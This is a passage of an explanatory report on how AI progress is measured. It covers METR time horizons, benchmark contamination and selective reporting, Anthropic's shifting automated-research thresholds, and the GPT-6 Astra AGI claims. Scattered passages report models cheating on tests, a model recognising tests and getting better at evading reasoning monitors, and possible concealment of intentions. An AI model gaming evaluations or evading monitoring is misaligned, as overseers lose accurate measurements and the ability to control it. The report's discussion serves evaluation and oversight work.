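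The new suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Citing The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He doesn't give a success rate, which can matter a lot, as Opus 4.5's two horizons show. He also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

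Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They improved somewhat at designing evaluations, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But there were too few tasks of this kind to show a trend like the one for software.

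OpenAI's own records also suggest that models do much worse on ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A 50% horizon on this work would therefore be no more than a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's new suite. Success rates also varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

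Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. According to Faisal, Naam estimates 80% horizons on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from the chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam attributes the gap to the use of tasks that a computer can mark, which tends to exclude messy work. METR's finding that scores fall under a fuller assessment supports this explanation. But the exact size of the gap is doubtful, because the companies and METR use different tasks and ways of estimating how long a person would need. Both sets of data show rapid improvement during 2026.

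### Seen questions, faulty marking and selective reporting

A score can be misleading even if a model follows all the rules during a test. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the test's questions and answers. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and can solve half of the remaining 70, it will score 65%, although its score on new questions would be 50%. Memorisation also makes newer models look better than older ones, because a test published in 2024 can't have been in the training data of a model from 2023. Testers can check for memorisation by writing new questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether the score drops.

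Tests may also contain mistakes. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, together nearly a third of the suite. METR says these tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to exploit or had scoring errors.

If a test marks correct solutions to 10% of its problems as wrong, a perfect programmer will score 90%. A model's score of 97% on the same test is suspicious, because the model must have given some wrong answers that the test marks as correct. It may have seen those answers in training.

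Selective reporting can make scores look better even when the test itself is sound. For example, a model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 separate questions correctly will usually score between 40% and 60%. A developer that runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result will, on average, report about 58%. The same problem arises if a developer tries many benchmarks and reports only those where its model leads.

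An independent tester's list can also be selective, even if the tester doesn't intend to mislead. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable, but it lacks the capacity to test every model. Models that cheat often or exceed the test suite's range are harder to measure, so the strongest models may be missing from METR's chart. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record.

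A model may also do worse than it could when it recognises a test. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping a test private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. But it also stops outsiders from finding faulty tasks, and METR's revision shows that there can be many. METR publishes its analysis code and results, so others can check the calculations but not the private tasks. Because a model has to see the questions, METR also has to find a company that won't keep the data when it tests an open model on another company's computers.

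Independent testing prevents developers from choosing which results count, but it is slow. METR does about 1,000 runs for each model. In theory these take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and by then the developer may have announced its own scores to millions of people.

Testers may also need the developer's cooperation. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without some of its usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat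 the evaluation as formal oversight.

Reading the record of what a model did can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the final score. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. Without such reviews, METR would have counted much of Sol's cheating as success.

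This method depends on the model leaving visible evidence. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training models to have acceptable-looking reasoning, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. But Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does. If METR detects less cheating in a future model, the model may be more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR doesn't think a traditional pre-release test can determine which, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

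Regularly replacing the tasks deals with memorised answers and adds tasks that strong models can fail, but it can also change the measured time horizon of a model that has stayed the same. Between METR's first suite and Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the new suite lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. Testers can keep results comparable by running old models on the new tasks, but METR could do this for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

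Longer tasks are also expensive to time. At $100 an hour, having three people attempt a 40-hour task would cost $12,000, and doing this for 50 tasks would cost $600,000. Some would fail, and METR's method leaves their times out. Estimating the times is much cheaper, but then a claim that a model can do "a week's work" depends partly on someone's guess.

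## Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research

An inaccurate time horizon can mislead people about the pace of AI progress, but an inaccurate test can do more harm when a company uses it to decide how carefully to handle a model. Since 2023, Anthropic has made such decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that can do AI research, because such a system might speed up progress so much that people can't check new models for dangers in time. Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times, and by early 2026 it was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed it.

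### An entry-level researcher who works remotely

In October 2024, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at the ability either to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or to accelerate AI progress dramatically. In March 2025, it split this into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for automating the entry-level researcher's work and AI R&D-5 for accelerating progress.

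Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to protect any model that reaches AI R&D-4 from theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic must also explain in writing what harm the model could do by pursuing the wrong goals, and how the company has reduced that risk. If a model reaches AI R&D-5, Anthropic must also protect it from theft by states.

"Fully automate" is a strict condition, like a rule that a system must pass every task. A model that wrote better code than anyone at Anthropic but never noticed when an experiment had gone wrong would stay below AI R&D-4, even if it made research much faster. AI R&D-5 could still apply, because it depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic measured this in "effective compute", which treats better methods as if they were extra computing power, and estimated the average yearly growth from 2018 to 2024 as:

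4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training) ≈ 35

A model would reach AI R&D-5 if two years of such growth happened in one, an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. Anthropic calls the last of the three factors an informal estimate. Changing it from 3 to 2 would lower the threshold to about 550 times, and changing it to 4 would raise the threshold to about 2,200 times.

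### How the tests stopped working

Originally, under version 2.2, Anthropic could establish that a model was below both thresholds by showing that it couldn't do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's time horizons suggest that showing this became difficult in November 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which completed about half of METR's five-hour tasks.

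Tests closer to research also became too easy. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. CORE-Bench could help rule out weak models, since a model that can't reproduce a known result is unlikely to do original research. But it couldn't show whether a strong model had crossed the threshold, because that model may still be unable to choose which experiment to run next.

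Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* called the decision to keep that model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) "non-trivial". On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold either, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### A survey of 16 employees

Later that month, Anthropic published a report arguing that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already saturated, so the company's conclusion depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements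 to the software around it.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, they would have given the same answer as if they had all thought it was 1%. But a 45% chance would have been a good reason to start preparing for the model to cross the threshold.

Five of the 16 initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

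Following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose two employees overestimate the model because they misread the question, and two others underestimate it for the same reason. Anthropic would correct the first two mistakes and never discover the others. METR considered this a minor issue and saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It was more concerned about the wide range covered by the lowest answer, and about whether employees can judge how AI affects their work at all.

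METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research in the months it had been public. The lack of reports is good evidence about a model already in use, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release one. METR also pointed out that research could speed up enormously before AI fully automated it, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

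### A doubling in the rate of progress

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the ruling on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work and referred instead to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of progress.

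Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model can cross the threshold in two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects them to, and the automation of research is a plausible explanation for much of the increase.

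The second condition requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also be twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

The choice of baseline matters because progress had already sped up. In April 2026, Denain and Barry of Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, which they attributed to reasoning models. Suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year until a new training method increased this to 15. Doubling the old rate would take 16 points a year, while doubling the new rate would take 30. The higher baseline makes sense if the aim is to detect AI speeding up its own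 development, but it also means that progress can become very fast before any duties apply.

The cause of a speed-up can be hard to establish too. A company may buy more computing power, hire more researchers and give them all a better AI assistant in the same year. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, whose gains were above the earlier trend. It judged that AI-accelerated research had not caused the gains, and that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. It based the second judgement mainly on its own experience of using the model.

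Two system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, show how Anthropic applied the threshold in mid-2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Comparing a new model with a stronger one saves work, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the one about the stronger model. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be about as good as Mythos 5 at AI research, but concluded that it was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers and hadn't caused a dramatic acceleration.

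### How much faster must researchers become?

Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't double the speed of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, by AI safety researcher Greenblatt, gives a rough way to convert productivity gains into faster progress. It defines an AI's level by how much faster a company's employees would have to work, with only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023, to be as useful as they are with the help of the AI being rated.

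He assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from better software and that shortages of computing power cancel out some of the gain from faster work. If Y is the speed-up in research work and c is the share of the gain that is lost, then:

overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + (Y − 1) × (1 − c))

| Speed-up in research work | No gain lost | A quarter lost | Half lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
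| 3 times | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Greenblatt's best guess is that overall progress would be about 3.2 times as fast if research work became 10 times as fast, because he expects computing power to become a bigger obstacle as research speeds up. By his formula, doubling the overall rate of progress would require research work to become 3.5 times as fast if none of the gain were lost, 4.3 times if a quarter were lost and 6 times if half were lost.

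Estimates of how much AI speeds up research today differ widely. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced that model, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. If a quarter of the gain were lost and both figures applied to all research work, the fourfold estimate would make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, which is close to Anthropic's threshold, while the 1.6 estimate would make it only 1.2 times as fast, which is far below the threshold.

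The gap may exist partly because output and speed are different. A researcher who uses AI to make 40 charts, instead of the ten she would have made by hand, has quadrupled her output but may not have learned anything sooner.

Greenblatt names four levels. "3x AIs" and "10x AIs" speed up research work threefold and tenfold. A "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" beats the best experts at virtually every mental task they could do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. The last level is AI far more capable than people in general.

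He expected a 3x AI to seem about as smart as a new junior engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's hires. A reader later suggested in a comment that OpenAI's o3 already seemed as smart as a new junior engineer at the 60th percentile. If so, o3 matched the description of a 3x AI long before anyone had good evidence of a threefold speed-up. Impressions of how smart a model is can therefore be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

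Other comments exposed a problem with the definition. Companies use AI models to generate training data and grade other models' answers, which employees couldn't do on the same scale however fast they worked. If this work counts, even older models may have provided a huge speed-up. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do. But under that definition, an AI that was mediocre at employees' usual work and extremely good at producing training exercises could transform AI progress while still being rated at a low level.

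### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic started publishing a prototype R&D Automation Index, a more direct measure of how much of its research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

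Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company released the 26% figure alongside three measurements of the pace of AI development.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Models can rate far more work than people could read, but the line between close direction and supervision is vague, and Claude may tend to give itself too much credit. Anthropic could measure how often people agree with Claude's ratings by having them rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing those ratings. Outside evaluators could run this check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its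 research and development* that the company plans to let such evaluators work inside it, with access comparable to that of employees.

Even with perfect ratings, an index could be misleading because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A contributor to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to measuring the fraction of work done by AI for this reason. For example, a team might do 100 tasks a month, none led by Claude, and then have Claude lead 35 extra checks that nobody would have done before. Claude would now lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 might not be finished any sooner.

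The rise from under 1% to 26% is still good evidence that Anthropic's staff gave Claude much more independence during those six months. It doesn't show how much faster research became, which is what the policy's acceleration test requires.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. This is a lower bar than Anthropic's old threshold, which required AI to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher.

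OpenAI made the measurements itself, and some of them don't fit the title of intern well. Its agents succeeded on only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that over half of those successes needed human intervention. An intern with this record would need a lot of supervision, though it is much easier to have an agent try again.

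The two companies also have different incentives. OpenAI had publicly set itself the goal of building a research intern, so it gained good publicity by announcing success and might be tempted to do so too early. Crossing Anthropic's threshold brings the company extra work and expense, so Anthropic might be tempted to delay admitting that it has crossed it.

### When to act on an uncertain test

OpenAI's safety policy has a "High" level of cyber capability and a more dangerous "Critical" level. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, before it was certain that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents this as a precaution. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had.

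Five days after OpenAI's precautionary decision in February, Anthropic ruled that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, although it had found the threshold difficult to rule out. Anthropic had once promised to be more cautious with models leaving the ASL-2 standard, treating them as having crossed a threshold unless it could show they were sufficiently far below it. In practice, the ruling departed less from that promise than it might seem, because Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, which covered much of what AI R&D-4 would have required.

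A company that takes precautions below the danger threshold will miss fewer dangerous systems but act on more harmless ones. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at a score of 90, and a test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. A system with a true score of 92 is dangerous, but it will score below 90 about 31% of the time. If the company takes precautions at any result of 86 or more, it will miss this system only about 7% of the time. But a harmless system with a true score of 84 will then trigger the precautions about 31% of the time.

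| Test and trigger | Dangerous system (92) missed | Harmless system (84) triggers precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 4, act at 90 | 31% | 7% |
| Standard deviation 4, act at 86 | 7% | 31% |
| Standard deviation 2, act at 88 | 2% | 2% |

The choice between the first two rows depends on which mistake is worse. If missing a dangerous model could lead to a catastrophe, and a false alarm means a month of unnecessary security work, the company should act at 86 or even lower. The last row shows that better measurement reduces both kinds of error. Averaging four tests would halve the standard deviation only if their errors were independent. For example, surveying more employees wouldn't remove the bias from a leading question, because the question biases all of their answers.

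### What experts want from thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society about who should make such decisions. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
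|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether systems exceed them | 1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

By these standards, Anthropic's process in early 2026 was weak. Anthropic wrote the threshold, surveyed its own employees and judged its own model against it. METR checked the reasoning but discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything from the review, and METR wants future reviews to have no such veto. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

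The experts agreed much less about the details. Support for thresholds expressed in numbers was moderate (0.62). They were almost evenly split on whether governments and companies should set thresholds together, with governments providing the outer limits (−0.03). Respondents outside the private sector were more worried than those inside it that the limits of current tests make thresholds hard to set (averages of 1.46 and 0.67). Schuett and colleagues warn that respondents were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and that the survey may have implied they were.

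### Learning, or moving the goal

Experts in the survey also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which Schuett and colleagues took to mean frequently updated. So revising its thresholds doesn't by itself count against Anthropic, since it would be a mistake for a company to keep a bad threshold just to look consistent.

There are good arguments for the revisions. The work of one junior researcher was a rough proxy for the danger that AI progress could become too fast to control, and the new acceleration test addresses that danger more directly. The new policy still covers the concern that models might pursue harmful goals. It sets a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and Anthropic promises to report on that risk whether or not a model could replace a researcher. Anthropic also publishes its changes, so anyone can compare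 the versions.

But the timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the threshold two weeks after admitting that it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. The replacement refers to the company's entire research staff. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024, when it turned a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own into only a checkpoint, because it no longer believed that the ability called for stronger safeguards. Both times, it replaced a trigger that models might have reached fairly soon with a more distant one. Anthropic may have had sound reasons each time, but a company that wanted to avoid the duties attached to the thresholds could have made the same changes.

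Anthropic could reduce this suspicion by continuing to test models against an old threshold for a year or two after replacing it. If a model crossed the old threshold, the company could explain publicly why the safeguards it once promised were no longer necessary. Anthropic could also restore a lower threshold, since version 3.4 acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible. The ruling that Opus 5 isn't close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers doesn't settle whether it could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

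## OpenAI's five stages and the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Anthropic publishes its thresholds and announces when it changes them. The public learned about OpenAI's scale of general ability from the press. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI used five stages internally to track its progress towards human-level AI:

| Stage | What a system can do |
|---|---|
| 1: Conversation | talk with people in ordinary language |
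| 2: Reasoning | solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | act on a user's behalf, for several days if necessary |
| 4: Innovation | come up with new inventions |
| 5: Organisations | do the work of a whole organisation |

At the time, OpenAI placed its technology at stage 1 and thought it was approaching stage 2.

Stage 3 describes a way of working and sets no expert standard, since it has no pass mark or reference group. An agent that spends a week booking a company's flights without supervision is at stage 3 even if many of the bookings are bad. A program that drafts contracts better than nine out of ten lawyers but waits for instructions after each draft hasn't reached stage 3, although DeepMind's table would put it at Level 3 for that task.

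The top stages also go beyond human level, since no one person can do the work of an organisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for minds that greatly outperform the best human minds in many general fields. He distinguishes faster minds, minds of better quality and collections of many smaller minds. Stage 5 resembles a collection of smaller minds. Stage 4 may involve minds of better quality, if the inventions are ones that people couldn't have made. OpenAI may have meant only what ordinary inventors and organisations achieve, but the descriptions in the press are too short to make this clear.

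The order of the stages is also doubtful, and they look more like a list of future products than steps on one scale. On a proper scale, a system at stage 5 should be able to do everything in stages 1 to 4. But many people work independently for days without being able to solve doctoral-level problems, and a taxi company can run well without employing anyone who has a doctorate or invents anything. OpenAI's own systems didn't move neatly through the stages in 2026 either. An unreleased model produced a proposed proof of a famous mathematics problem, which sounds like stage 4, while the company's research agents still needed human help with over half of the longer tasks they completed.

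### The charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI had an official definition of AGI long before it had stages. Its charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition gives no numerical threshold for autonomy, performance relative to humans or the share of economically valuable work.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticises the definition in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) because economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If a government doubled nurses' pay, for example, nursing would make up a larger share of economically valuable work, and a system that couldn't nurse would be further from AGI even though its abilities hadn't changed. OpenAI's GDPval is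 the closest thing to a test of the charter definition, but it leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people.

For several years, a great deal of money depended on this definition. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and got a licence to its "pre-AGI" technology. Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI's rule that its own board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences would not cover. The rule then changed several times:

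| Date | Who or what decided that OpenAI had AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | access to any AGI |
| 2023 agreement | a profit test of about $100 billion | access to any AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | its share of OpenAI's revenue and some exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | no one | nothing |

The profit test became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. The $100 billion therefore came from a cap on investors' returns, not from a measure of intelligence. It was also less exact than it looks, because the condition was an ability to generate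 profits, and someone might have had to forecast what a new system would earn.

Microsoft (2025) announced the panel of independent experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI before the two companies' revenue-sharing agreement ended. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 in any case, but would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

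The companies did not say who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. This would have been a serious weakness in a dispute. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its product revenue, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). On $50 billion of annual product revenue, Microsoft's share would be $10 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had a strong reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft an equally strong reason to fight the declaration.

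On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Irish Times reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity in return for certainty. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

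### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four months later, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In an interview he went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

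Within days, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which has its own journal and research conference, has an obvious interest in the question.

Brockman's remarks to journalists were milder than the headlines. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not officially declare AGI, and calls Brockman's statement a historical claim, like saying that the smartphone era began with the first crude smartphone. Such a claim is almost impossible to refute, because no test today can show how people will look back on 2026. Brockman did give some reasons, including Astra's speed at filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had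 recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

This was Huang's second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. His first, in March, relied on a definition, while in September he gave readers nothing to check. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang thought this was already possible, and stressed that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By Fridman's definition, an AI that built a single, briefly popular app could count as AGI. Huang benefits from excitement about AI because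 Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, though that doesn't make him wrong.

### Why Astra got both 62.7% and 99.9%

Brockman also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) explains that an AI agent has to explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan its moves without instructions. Earlier in 2026, models did very poorly on the test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

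On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between requests | notes it has chosen to carry forward | its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed |
| Reasoning effort | maximum | high |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

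In a game, stepping on a blue tile might open a door two rooms away, and a model that discovers this on move 5 may need to know it again on move 50. With the standard harness, the model still has that information only if it made a note, and taking good notes is a useful skill but a different one from learning the game. With the adapter, the model can use the reasoning it did at the time.

Constantin (2026) also points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that, with the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% at reasoning effort "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. When both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

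Constantin's title goes too far, though. The adapter lets the model keep its reasoning, but the model still has to do that reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, had already tripled the scores of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so tripling that would give about 23%, far below Astra's 99.9%. Most of that gap must come from the model.

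With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, an increase of 55 points in one generation. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

The standard harness score is better for comparing Astra with a Google model because both models would work under the same conditions, though identical conditions can unfairly limit some models' performance. The adapter score is more useful for judging what Astra can do, since OpenAI's customers can use similar features. It is sensible to publish both scores, as ARC Prize did, and to say which harness produced each.

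Neither number shows that Astra is generally intelligent. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the test's levels, but beating the median is only the Level 2 standard on DeepMind's scale, and these games are only one kind of task. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, not all of human intelligence. OpenAI's launch post quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested", but ARC Prize stated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

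### Astra and the published criteria

AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and several of the proposed ones have never been tried on Astra. For the first two criteria below, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The other rows compare more of the criteria it collected with the results available by late 2026:

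| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | conversation like a human's | earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | creating something that the system's designers can't explain by its design | earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test | making coffee in a stranger's home | none, as Astra has no body |
| Employment test | doing the jobs that people are paid to do | results on separate work tasks, not whole jobs |
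| ARC-AGI-3 | learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| METR's time horizon | completing long tasks, mostly in software | about a working week |
| DeepMind's levels | a minimum performance over most tasks | no measured percentiles for most tasks |

These criteria can't all be conditions for AGI. The coffee test, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* traces to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, rules out any system without a body. The society also lists benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. Someone who thinks general intelligence is purely mental can ignore these tests, but then has to explain why physical abilities don't count.

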